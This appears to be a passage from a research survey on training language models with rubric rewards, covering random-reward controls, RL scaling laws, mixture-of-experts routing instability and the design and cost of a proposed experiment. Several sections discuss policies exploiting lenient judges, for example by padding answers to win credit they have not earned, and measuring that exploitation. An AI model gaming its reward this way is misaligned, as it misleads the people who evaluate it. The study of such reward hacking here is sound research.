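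At the end of the main pretraining stage, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The next stage, mid-training, uses more selective data. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, so an OLMo model can also benefit from them, at least at some checkpoints.

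The later checkpoint is more accurate and writes better answers, so these results alone could fit Chen and colleagues' explanation. To rule this out, Mao and colleagues had each of the two checkpoints write four answers to each of 500 questions, then assigned random rewards. They trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers. Within each set, the two checkpoints learned from identical answers with identical rewards. The team repeated this 16 times:

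| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.61 and 0.21), and a few very successful runs produced much of the difference. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, it gained more in only 6 of the 16 pairs of runs and less in 9. Only one result remained significant after correction for multiple tests: on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint's accuracy changed more, up or down. The experiment is therefore better evidence that starting points differ in how strongly they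 respond to random rewards than that they differ in how much they improve.

These runs used no clipping, so clipping is not necessary for a large gain. Both checkpoints were trained on the same answers, so the accuracy of those answers cannot explain why the checkpoints responded differently. Recall of specific answers is unlikely because the problems were new, but the later checkpoint may have learned the method from similar word problems in the mid-training data.

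*Reasoning or Memorization?* found no benefit from random rewards on new arithmetic problems, whereas Mao and colleagues sometimes did. The two studies used different models and problems, and Mao and colleagues saw large gains in only some runs, so a few repeats could easily miss them. Their study does not establish which property of a checkpoint makes it respond to random rewards. It could be a skill the model rarely uses, or something as superficial as finishing an answer properly. One OLMo-3 checkpoint scored 15.5% under the usual scoring but 53% when everything after its first answer was ignored, because it often went on to invent another question.

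The explanations are partly compatible. Random updates can move a policy in many directions, and the policy's existing behaviors and memorized content affect whether it gets better or worse. Nobody has yet shown how to predict the outcome from the starting model.

### The case for a control in rubric training

A policy may improve during rubric training because the updates bring out something it could already do, even though a rubric judge usually supplies more information than a random reward. A gain on one model family therefore does not show that the policy learned anything from the rubric, unless the same policy gains less from a control reward that lacks the rubric's information. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls for reinforcement learning in general.

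For rubrics, the simplest control is to shuffle the scores among the answers to a question. If four answers score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the worst might get 1.0 and the best might get 0. The advantages keep the same sizes but no longer depend on quality. Another control is to score each answer with the rubric from a different question. This keeps the judge's general biases, such as a bias toward long answers, but removes most of the question-specific signal.

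In a hypothetical example, a policy gains 10 points with the right rubrics, 6 with rubrics from other questions and 1 with shuffled scores. Of the 10 points, 4 depend on matching the rubric to the question, 5 come from general preferences, and 1 requires no information from the scores. The rubrics from other questions should cover related topics, because nearly all answers about asthma would tie at zero on a rubric about a broken leg.

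One control run with random rewards is not enough, because results can vary widely between runs. Mao and colleagues trained a late OLMo-2 checkpoint 32 times with random rewards on ordinary word problems. Starting from 20.5% accuracy, three runs gained more than 10 points and 15 ended at 5% or lower. The same rubric could look worthless or excellent depending on which run a team used as its control. Each policy size also needs its own control runs. If larger models benefit more from spurious rewards, a rubric gain that grows with size may not mean that larger policies learn more from the rubric.

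The size of this problem in rubric training is unknown, because the evidence comes mainly from mathematics with checkable answers. Mao and colleagues also saw gains from random rewards in some runs on programming and on questions about invented facts, but those tasks have checkable answers too. Medical advice has no single final answer to recall, so the effect could be smaller there. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning improved little with almost any reward. Many rubric studies start from instruction-tuned models that may have had such training.

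A limited search found no rubric study that tested random rewards or shuffled rubrics, though one may exist. In the nearest comparison, by Gunjal and colleagues, a 7B Qwen policy did better with rubrics written for each question than with ratings that used no rubric. Both policies started from the same model, so the difference is some evidence that the rubrics helped, but it does not show how much of the total improvement a reward that carried no information would have produced.

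## How learning speed and stability change with model size and architecture

Most research on how policy size affects reinforcement learning uses mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The policy has no judge whose errors it could exploit, so these studies show how size affects learning when the reward is almost always right. They provide a baseline for rubric training but little direct evidence about it.

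### From 0.5B to 72B

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO, trained both pretrained-only (base) and instruction-tuned versions, and ran each configuration three times. Their main measure was the test loss L, the share of 500 new problems that the policy got wrong. They found that it follows a power law:

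log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

N is the number of parameters. X is the resource spent on training, either compute or the number of training problems. On a plot with logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line, with E(N) setting its height and k(N) its steepness. Tan and colleagues call k(N) the learning efficiency and model it as

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the limit that efficiency approaches as models grow, and N₀ is the size at which it reaches half that limit. For the base models, a fit to the sizes up to 32B gave K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion when X is compute. These values imply the following:

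| Policy | k(N) | Reduction in test loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7B | 0.044 | 10% |
| 14B | 0.068 | 14% |
| 32B | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72B | 0.122 | 25% |

Doubling model size from 7B to 14B raises efficiency by more than half, but going from 32B to 72B raises it by only about a quarter. The 72B value is a prediction, since the team left that model out of the fit. They report that the prediction closely matched the real training curve. The paper gives no formula for E(N), so the test covers how steeply the 72B model's loss falls but not how accurate the model is.

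The way k is measured also favors larger models. A 5-point drop in error rate reduces loss by about 5% for a weak policy that starts at 94%, but by 10% for one that starts at 50%. Some of the larger models' higher efficiency may therefore come from starting with fewer errors.

The evidence that efficiency levels off is weaker than the evidence that it rises with model size. The formula for k(N) always has a limit, so a good fit cannot show that one exists. Estimates of N₀ ranged from 11.5 to 17.4 billion for the base models and from 17.1 to 28.3 billion for the instruction-tuned ones, so the efficiency of the 72B models could be from 72% to 86% of the estimated limit. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test larger models.

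With little compute, the 32B model did better than the 72B despite the larger model's steeper curve, because a smaller model can take more training steps with the same compute. Training on mathematics improved results in mathematics but hardly changed them on programming and science questions. On logic puzzles, some larger models got worse, particularly at 14B.

The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. The same formula fitted well, and they conclude that the law does not depend on architecture. But the fitted values differ between the families. In the curves based on compute and each model's early training, efficiency is 0.037 for both the 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama instruction-tuned models, but 0.103 for the 72B Qwen and 0.077 for the 70B Llama. The Llama estimate is rough because there were only four Llama sizes and repeated runs of the 70B model differed by about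 4 points.

### Settings that suit one size and not another

Tan and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every model. If the best values change with model size, these settings suited some sizes better than others.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, measured how the best values change with compute. Their policies were small networks that play Starpilot and Craftax, two games with computer-generated levels, and not language models. They trained with A2C, an older algorithm that uses a critic. For each of several compute budgets, they tried 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on four model sizes, then fitted a power law to the best ones. In a separate set of runs they found the best model size for each budget. In each case

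best value = a × C^d

where C is compute and d is the exponent:

| Setting | d, Starpilot | d, Craftax | Change when compute grows 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.44 | 0.43 | 7.6 and 7.2 times larger |
| Batch size | 0.39 | 0.26 | 6.0 and 3.3 times larger |
| Learning rate | −0.023 | −0.082 | 10% and 31% lower |

Model size here means the number of calculations per game frame. At ten times the compute, settings predicted from smaller runs did almost as well as the best ones in both games. The learning-rate exponents are small, and even the sign of the Craftax exponent is uncertain, because it was slightly positive until the researchers added the largest budget to the fit.

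Taken alone, these exponents suggest that a shared learning rate does little harm if the batch grows with the model. Comparisons of language models often keep the batch fixed too, and then the learning rate has to make up for it. A rough calculation shows by how much. Combining the exponents for Starpilot, a model that is 4.6 times larger (as 32B is to 7B) needs a batch 3.8 times larger and a learning rate 8% lower. For Craftax, the figures are 2.5 times and 25%. When Zheng and colleagues rounded a batch size, they changed the learning rate by the square root of the change in the batch. If the batch stays at its 7B value, the same rule gives

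Starpilot: 0.92 / √3.8 ≈ 0.47

Craftax: 0.75 / √2.5 ≈ 0.47

In both games, the best learning rate for the 32B model would be slightly less than half that for the 7B model. Using the 7B rate for both would train the 32B policy at about twice its best rate, and any instability could be mistaken for an effect of model size.

Nobody has shown that these exponents apply to language models. The calculation also assumes that each model gets the best compute budget for its size, and it applies the square-root rule to a much larger change than rounding requires. It shows how a comparison can become unfair, but not which learning rate to use at 32B. A safer comparison would try several learning rates at each size, but Mahmoud and colleagues used one rate for all their rubric runs at 7B, 14B and 32B.

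The Craftax runs also show that which of two model sizes performs better can depend on when training stops. The larger model led at 10¹⁴ calculations, trailed at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think this is because agents first learned to fight enemies, then found that entering a dungeon earned more and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs little extra capacity, so the smaller model could benefit from seeing more data for the same compute. A rubric also rewards several things at once, and a policy could drop one as it learns another, but these game results are only an analogy.

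### Curves with a ceiling

A straight line on logarithmic axes has no plateau, but real training often slows down. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a curve with a ceiling to the pass rate R, the average share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems that they kept out of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

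R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain. A larger B makes the middle of the curve steeper. With made-up values of R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.45 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.54 after 8,000 and 0.58 after 32,000.

In one study, an 8B dense model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second. The study also included Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token. A curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted its results up to 45,000. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and surpassed the 8B model's performance with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models differ in pretraining and architecture as well as size, so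 the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

The ceiling, A, also depends on the training recipe. In one 8B experiment, computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeats of the final recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A policy that levels off at 0.52 may therefore be able to improve much further with better numerical settings.

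Larger batches also slowed early learning but raised the performance ceiling, as did allowing longer answers. The batch-size result is evidence from a language model that supports the concern about fixed batches. With smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out training problems still rose. A recipe that leads in a short comparison can therefore end up worse after longer training.

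The two formulas are also hard to tell apart in short runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the curve with a ceiling to a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and both fit the observed training almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only late, after more compute than most training budgets allow. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues trained their 8B model for 7,400 steps, whereas the longest rubric run by Mahmoud and colleagues lasted 475. Even a good fit to a run of that length would be weak evidence of its eventual ceiling.

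### How a router can disturb training

Architecture affects stability as well as speed. For each token, the router in a mixture-of-experts model scores a set of small networks, called experts, and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores.

Training software usually runs the policy in two programs, a fast inference engine that generates the answers and a training engine that calculates the updates. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so their results differ slightly. These differences usually change a token's probability only a little in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model they can change which experts process the token. For example, if two experts have scores of 2.0001 and 2.0000 and only one place remains, a rounding difference can reverse their order and send the token to a different expert, which may change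 the token's probability considerably.

GRPO and similar algorithms depend on a ratio of these probabilities:

ratio = probability under the current policy / probability when the answer was written

The importance ratio corrects for changes to the policy since it generated the answer, so the ratio should be 1 before any update. But if the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the training engine, using a different expert, gives it 0.3, the ratio is 3 even though the policy has not changed.

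If the answer did well and its advantage is positive, clipping removes the token from the update, so a useful example is lost. If the advantage is negative, GRPO does not clip high ratios, and the token's gradient is three times as large as it should be. Some software avoids a false ratio by recalculating the old probability in the training engine. But the answers still come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, so the mismatch remains unless it is corrected.

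Updates cause a second problem because they also change the router. In a 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B model, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer. This matters most when a team uses one batch of answers for several updates, which is common because generating answers is slow. By the last update, the current policy may send many tokens through experts that were not used to generate them.

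Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the mismatch between the training and inference engines before any update. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine, then ran the same text through the training engine. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a dense 8B Qwen3 model. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one.

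In one of their training comparisons, a GRPO run on a fine-tuned version of this model collapsed at step 120, and its best average score on four mathematics tests was 48.8%. A run with the algorithm that Zheng, Liu and colleagues proposed did not collapse and reached 66.8%.

### Changing the ratio or replaying the route

That algorithm, GSPO, replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer:

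ratio = ( current probability of the answer / old probability of the answer )^(1/number of tokens)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, an answer of four tokens with ratios of 1.6, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.0 has an overall ratio of exactly 1. Zheng, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B stably with GSPO and reached higher accuracy than with GRPO for the same compute. Clipping excluded about a hundred times as many tokens under GSPO as under GRPO, which suggests that many of GRPO's token-level updates were mostly noise.

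Another solution, Ma and colleagues' Rollout Routing Replay, keeps the token ratios. It records which experts the inference engine used for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still calculates each expert's weight, so the router can keep learning. Replay halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value. Ma and colleagues report that it prevented collapse and improved scores but slowed training by 3.45%.

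Later results are less uniform. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, spent hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours on a 30B mixture-of-experts model. They compared Ma and colleagues' method with an older form of replay, which fixes the experts that the training engine would have chosen for the old policy. The better choice depended on how many updates each batch of answers served:

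| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Replaying the inference engine's experts brought no gain; correcting the ratio for the mismatch was enough |
| 2 | Replaying the training engine's experts worked better |
| 4 or 8 | Replaying the inference engine's experts worked better |

With one update per batch, training quickly collapsed when the team left out the correction, even with replay. With two or four updates, it collapsed early if they left out either replay or clipping. Replay also introduces a bias, because it trains the policy as if it would always use the recorded experts, whereas the finished model chooses its own. The researchers think this bias outweighs the benefit of replay when the answers are fresh. They suggest that Ma and colleagues still saw a benefit with fresh answers because their runs lasted at most 180 steps and their inference engine used more precise numbers.

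A smaller mismatch does not guarantee better learning. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system for large models, reports that replay reduced the mismatch by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the reward followed the same upward curve with and without it. Replay added 1.9% to the time per step in the new system and 32% in an older one, so its overhead depends heavily on the software.

Recorded routes also go out of date as the router changes. In *PR2*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small predictor to guess which experts the router will soon select, used those experts to generate the answers, and replayed the same expert choices in training. On AIME 2024, their version of GRPO brought Qwen3-30B-A3B to 40.3%, 12.3 points above ordinary replay and 9.4 above GSPO. The test has only 30 problems, so the 12.3-point gap amounts to fewer than four problems.

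*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) applies a penalty that grows as the routing drifts further. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries alternative experts while generating answers, then uses replay so that training updates those same experts.

Most of these experiments use one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it is unclear how much of the instability is typical of mixture-of-experts models. Khatri and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout without replay and saw no instability. Their recipe does cap the probability ratio and use higher numerical precision in the last layer, and the added precision improved Scout's results.

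The collapse of a mixture-of-experts policy during rubric training is weak evidence against the rubric, because such policies can also collapse when a program checks every answer. A short successful run is not strong evidence of stability either. Zhang and colleagues reported 90 steps of rubric training on GLM-4.5-Air, but the GRPO run by Ma and colleagues did not collapse until step 120. The models and training settings differ, so this does not mean the GLM run was about to fail.

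### When a rubric curve levels off

Extending these learning curves to rubric rewards requires inference, because the experiments behind them had no judge. With a correct answer checker, a pass rate of 60% means that the policy solves 60% of the problems. With a rubric, the level of the curve also depends on the judge's mistakes. If all criteria have equal weight, the expected reward is

reward = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

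where q is the share of criteria that the answer really meets, m is the share of met criteria that the judge misses, and f is the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly credits.

Suppose a small policy meets half the criteria and a large one meets 80%, and the judge misses 5% of met criteria. The rewards under two invented judges would be:

| Judge | Small policy (q = 0.5) | Large policy (q = 0.8) | Gap |
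|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (f = 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Lenient (f = 0.40) | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

The real gap is 0.30, but the lenient judge's scores show little more than half of that. A perfect policy would score only 0.95 under either judge, so the reward curve's ceiling would reflect the judge's strictness rather than the policy's ability.

Training can also raise f, as it seems to have done in the *Rubric Dropout* runs. If f rises to 0.9 while the small policy still meets only half the criteria, the policy's reward reaches 0.93 and can increase very little after that. Fitting a ceiling to the nearly equal rewards of the three policy sizes in that study would suggest that all three had reached the same limit.

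A larger policy may meet most of a rubric before training, which leaves it little room to increase its reward. A researcher who looked only at the reward might then conclude that larger models learn less, the reverse of the usual relationship between size and learning speed.

When a curve is flat, the judge's verdicts can help distinguish these cases. If the judge credits almost every criterion in every answer, the policy has nothing more to learn from the rubric, whether or not the credits are deserved. If many criteria still get different verdicts within a group of answers, the policy can still learn from the rubric, but its capacity, the training settings or noise in the verdicts may be limiting its progress. Criteria that every answer fails are harder to interpret, because they may be beyond the policy's ability or the judge may be too strict.

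## How to test whether a rubric reward carries over

None of the experiments described so far varied policy size, model family and judge accuracy together, with repeated runs and a control reward. An experiment that did all this would take thousands of GPU-days. Medical questions suit it well, because rubrics for them already exist, physicians have written criteria that can be kept out of training, and published runs make it possible to estimate the compute needed.

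### Checks that need no training

Some problems show up before training starts. To check for them, every policy in the study answers the same few hundred questions, 16 times each.

The judge then grades the answers, and a panel of stronger models grades a sample of them. The judge's false-positive rate is the share of panel-rejected criteria that it credits. Researchers need to measure this rate separately for each model size and family. In the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so a difference of one or two percentage points between policies could come from the panel.

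This check can also rule out judges too weak to be useful. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three judges on chatbot conversations with known labels. Gemini-3-Flash gave the right label 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%. Llama's agreement with the known labels was no better than chance. Adding examples or taking a vote over repeated verdicts did not close these gaps.

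Researchers should also record how often each policy meets each criterion. If few criteria distinguish between a 32B policy's answers, a smaller gain at that size might only mean that the rubric was too easy.

Finally, researchers can edit the answers and see how the reward changes. For example, they can add padding, delete the key advice, or reword the answer without changing its meaning. Rewording shows how noisy the judge is. If deleting the key advice lowers the reward no more than rewording does, the rubric needs revision before anyone trains on it.

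Edit tests show which edits raise a reward, but they don't reliably predict the results of training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding correct material that no criterion required raised the additive reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in writing. After training, appropriateness fell sharply in medicine but rose in writing.

### The grid

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 |
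| Policy size | 7B, 14B and 32B, or the nearest available |
| Training reward | Rubric with a weak judge, rubric with a strong judge, shuffled scores |
| Seeds | At least three for each combination |

This makes 81 runs, of which 27 are controls. Including Qwen2.5 lets researchers compare the results with earlier studies. OLMo's pretraining data is public, so researchers can check whether it contained the test questions. Gemma adds a third developer. All three families have instruction-tuned models in roughly these sizes, and the models are dense, so unstable expert routing cannot be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

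Both judges should be open-weight models from outside the three families. A company can change or withdraw a hosted judge halfway through the study, and a judge from the same family as a policy may give that policy's style higher scores. GPT-OSS-120B could serve as the strong judge. The weak judge should make about as many errors as GPT-4o-mini in the checks before training.

In the control runs, the strong judge grades the answers as usual, and the software then shuffles the scores among the answers to the same question. The controls need as many seeds as the other runs, because results with uninformative rewards vary widely.

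### What to hold fixed and what to tune

Every run should use the same training questions, rubrics, judge versions, judge instructions, number of answers per question and answer-length limit. The length limit can still affect model families differently, so researchers should record how many answers it cuts off.

The best learning rate and batch size can change with model size, so they should be tuned for each policy. A single run of each setting is a poor basis for choosing between them. In their study of game-playing agents, Zheng and colleagues ran each setting with several seeds and averaged the middle half of the results, so that one lucky run could not decide the choice. They then resampled the seeds repeatedly and recorded which setting won each time. If several settings win often, none is clearly best.

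For rubric training, researchers should select each policy's setting by the reference reward, because selecting by the proxy reward could favour the learning rate at which the policy exploits the judge fastest. Each policy should then keep its setting under both judges and in the control runs, so that differences between rewards do not come from tuning. The questions used for tuning should not appear in the final evaluation.

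### Why compare at equal steps and at equal KL divergence

A team can compare policies after the same number of steps to see what a given training schedule produces, or at the same KL divergence to see how well the reward holds up after the same amount of change in the policy.

Comparing policies at equal training steps can give a different result from comparing them at equal KL divergence. In a made-up example, after 200 steps a 7B policy has gained 12 points at a KL divergence of 20, while a 32B policy has gained 8 points at a divergence of 10. At equal steps, the larger policy seems to benefit less. But if the 7B policy had also gained 8 points when its divergence was 10, the reward worked equally well for both, and the larger policy's divergence just grew more slowly.

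Using the same KL penalty for every policy doesn't solve this, because policies with the same penalty can still move different distances. The size of the penalty also affects how much better one reward looks than another. For the 4B policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric beat additive aggregation on appropriateness by 10.8 points without a penalty, 20.1 with a coefficient of 0.01 and 4.3 with 0.04.

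Researchers can save a checkpoint every 25 steps, estimate its KL divergence on a fixed set of questions, and interpolate the results at a few chosen KL values. They should also report the divergence per token, since the divergence of a whole answer tends to grow with its length.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy and reference reward | Training judge and panel grade answers to 300 questions every 25 steps | Overoptimization |
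| Exploitation rate | Compare the judge's new credits with the panel's verdicts | False credit among recent gains |
| Rubric-free preference | Judges from at least two families compare trained and untrained answers | Faults that the rubric ignores |
| Held-out expert criteria | Grade answers against physicians' criteria not used in training | Gains that exist only on the training rubric |
| Answer length | Average length and share of answers cut off | Padding |
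| Entropy | Average over the tokens the policy samples | A policy becoming too narrow or too erratic |
| Share of failed runs | Count runs that meet a definition written in advance | Instability |

The exploitation rate counts credits gained since the previous checkpoint, so checkpoints must be equally far apart in all runs.

For rubric-free comparisons, each judge should see every pair in both orders, and a win should count only if the judge picks the same answer both times. One judge is not enough, because judges can disagree widely. In the science comparisons of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the additively trained policy's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna did so in only 15. Experts should therefore also compare at least a sample of the answers.

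Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the evaluation questions inflates that score. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4B Qwen policy with rubric rewards and tested ten checkpoints on 81 questions. The best one beat the starting model by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they generated new answers and used another judge, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero. They acknowledge both the selection problem and the inconclusive retest. It is safer to fix the checkpoint in advance or choose it on separate questions.

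The final evaluation also needs many questions, and about 1,000 would be reasonable. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning on small budgets, describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500.

Failed runs should stay in the results, because dropping them makes an unstable reward look better. But the grid can detect only frequent failures. Each size has nine runs per judge (three families with three seeds each), so even if none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%.

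### How much results vary between seeds

Many papers calculate error bars by resampling the evaluation questions, which does not measure how much retraining the model would change the result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that runs varied about twice as much as these error bars suggest.

These are some published standard deviations between seeds, in percentage points:

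| Training reward | Policy | Measure | Seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rubric | Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | 3 | 2.2 |
| Additive rubric | Qwen3-8B | Appropriateness | 3 | 1.1 |
| ProRubric | Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | 3 | 2.7 |
| ProRubric | Qwen3-8B | Appropriateness | 3 | 1.8 |
| Additive rubric | Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 3 | 4.7 |
| Additive rubric | Qwen3-4B | Average of seven benchmarks | 3 | 0.6 |

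The rubric figures are rough, but they are close to the best available basis for planning. With three seeds, the true standard deviation could be half the estimate or six times the estimate. Standard deviations reported outside rubric training also differ. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3B Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five seeds, while Verma gives about 5 points for his own runs.

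The 8B policies in the table varied less than the 4B ones under both rewards, but three seeds per policy are too few to confirm that larger policies vary less.

### Estimating the interaction

The central question is whether the benefit of the rubric changes with policy size. Statisticians call this an interaction. For each size, the benefit is

benefit = average score with the rubric − average score with the control

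and the interaction is

interaction = benefit at 32B − benefit at 7B

If the rubric beats the control by 10 points at 7B and by 6 at 32B, the interaction is −4 points.

This calculation uses four averages, and each one adds noise. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and each average comes from n runs, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√n. A comparison of two rewards at one size has a standard error of only s√2/√n.

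The published ProRubric results make a good worked example, with additive aggregation taking the place of the control. ProRubric led by 10.8 points at 4B and by 16.3 at 8B, so the interaction is 5.5 points. With three runs behind each average, the standard error is

√( (2.7² + 2.2² + 1.8² + 1.1²) / 3 ) ≈ 2.4

The 95% interval from the 12 training runs is about 0 to 11 points, so ProRubric's lead might be the same at both sizes or twice as large at 8B.

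Verma gives the standard formula for the number of seeds needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two rewards at the usual 5% significance level:

seeds per reward ≈ 15.7 × s² / Δ²

For an interaction, the number doubles to 31.4 × s² / Δ² for each combination of size and reward. With s = 2 points, this gives:

| True difference | Seeds for a simple comparison | Seeds for an interaction |
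|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 5 |
| 3 points | 7 | 14 |
| 2 points | 16 | 31 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when that number is small. With three seeds per combination, a test can reliably detect only interactions of about 6.5 points or more. Averaging over three families lowers this threshold to about 3.7 points. If s were 5 points, as in Verma's runs, detecting a 5-point interaction would require 31 seeds.

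Using the same seeds for both rewards won't necessarily reduce the noise. ProRubric's lead at 4B was 15.5, 7.7 and 9.4 points for the three seeds, slightly more variation than one would expect from unrelated runs.

Three families are also a small sample. Suppose the interaction is +1, +3 and +5 points in the three. The average is +3, but a 95% confidence interval for the mean across families in general would run from about −2 to +8. The grid can show whether a reward carried over to these three families, but it provides much weaker evidence about a fourth.

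Which policy improves more can depend on whether researchers measure improvement in percentage points or by the share of errors eliminated. If a small policy improves from 50% to 60% and a large one from 80% to 88%, the small policy gains more points (10 against 8), but the large one eliminates a larger share of its errors (40% against 20%). Researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results and report the other as well.

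### What it would cost

Mahmoud and colleagues report the hardware and training time for their three policy sizes:

| Policy | H100 GPUs | Days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 1.5 | 24 |
| 14B | 16 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 32B | 32 | 4 | 128 |

One run at each size therefore takes 192 GPU-days. Two judges and three seeds bring this to 1,152, and three families to 3,456. The shuffled controls add 1,728, for a total of 5,184 GPU-days.

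Tuning would add about 410 GPU-days if each of the nine policies is trained for 100 steps at each of three learning rates, with one seed per setting. The whole experiment would then take about 5,600 GPU-days and cost about $270,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Other families may train faster or slower than Qwen2.5.

Judging could cost as much as training. Mahmoud and colleagues' 7B run made five passes over 12,519 questions, with 16 answers per question on each pass, so the judge graded about a million answers. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 to have Gemini-3-Flash grade 12,800 answers, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. At that price, a million answers cost about $940. But their rubrics averaged 7.4 criteria, and the medical rubrics have more than 30. If the price rises in proportion to the number of criteria, one run costs about $3,800. At these prices, 81 runs of this length would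 cost between $76,000 and $310,000.

The reference panel adds 18,000 gradings by frontier models to each run (300 questions, 20 checkpoints and three panel members), or about 1.5 million for the whole grid. Grading every 50 steps would halve the number, but the exploitation rates would no longer be directly comparable with the published ones.

### A cheaper version in stages

A team could get much of the useful information for about a quarter of the training cost:

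| Stage | Runs | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short trial | All nine policies, strong judge, one seed, 100 steps | 138 |
| 2. Families | Three policies of about 7B, strong judge and control, three seeds | 432 |
| 3. Size | One 32B policy from outside the Qwen family, strong judge and control, three seeds | 768 |
| Total | | 1,338 |

The short trial should catch early failures, such as the loss of appropriateness under additive aggregation. But a 100-step trial would miss overoptimization that starts after step 200, as it did in the 7B and 14B rubric runs.

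If the rubric doesn't beat the control at 7B in some family, the team can leave that family out of the third stage. This saves money, but a rubric that is too hard for a 7B policy might still work at 32B.

The cheaper version omits the weak judge, so it cannot show whether larger policies need a more accurate judge. It has no full runs at 14B, and it measures the effect of size in only one family, where three seeds can detect only a large interaction. If money is left over, extra seeds are most efficient at 7B. Increasing the seeds there from three to six adds 16% to the cost of comparing 7B with 32B and reduces the variance of the interaction estimate by 25% if both sizes are equally noisy.

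### What would count for and against carry-over

The criteria should be in writing before training starts. A strong case for carry-over would require all of the following under the strong judge:

- The rubric beats the shuffled control on the held-out expert criteria in every family and at every size.
- The interval for the interaction rules out a large loss of benefit at 32B, for example more than half the benefit at 7B.
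- The exploitation rate does not keep rising, and the reference reward does not fall while the proxy reward climbs.
- Judges without the rubric do not prefer the untrained policy's answers.
- Larger policies and other families do not have noticeably more failed runs.

The clearest evidence against carry-over would be a benefit that disappears or reverses at larger sizes or in another family, even after tuning and at equal KL divergence. Other results would point to a particular cause:

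| Result | Likely explanation |
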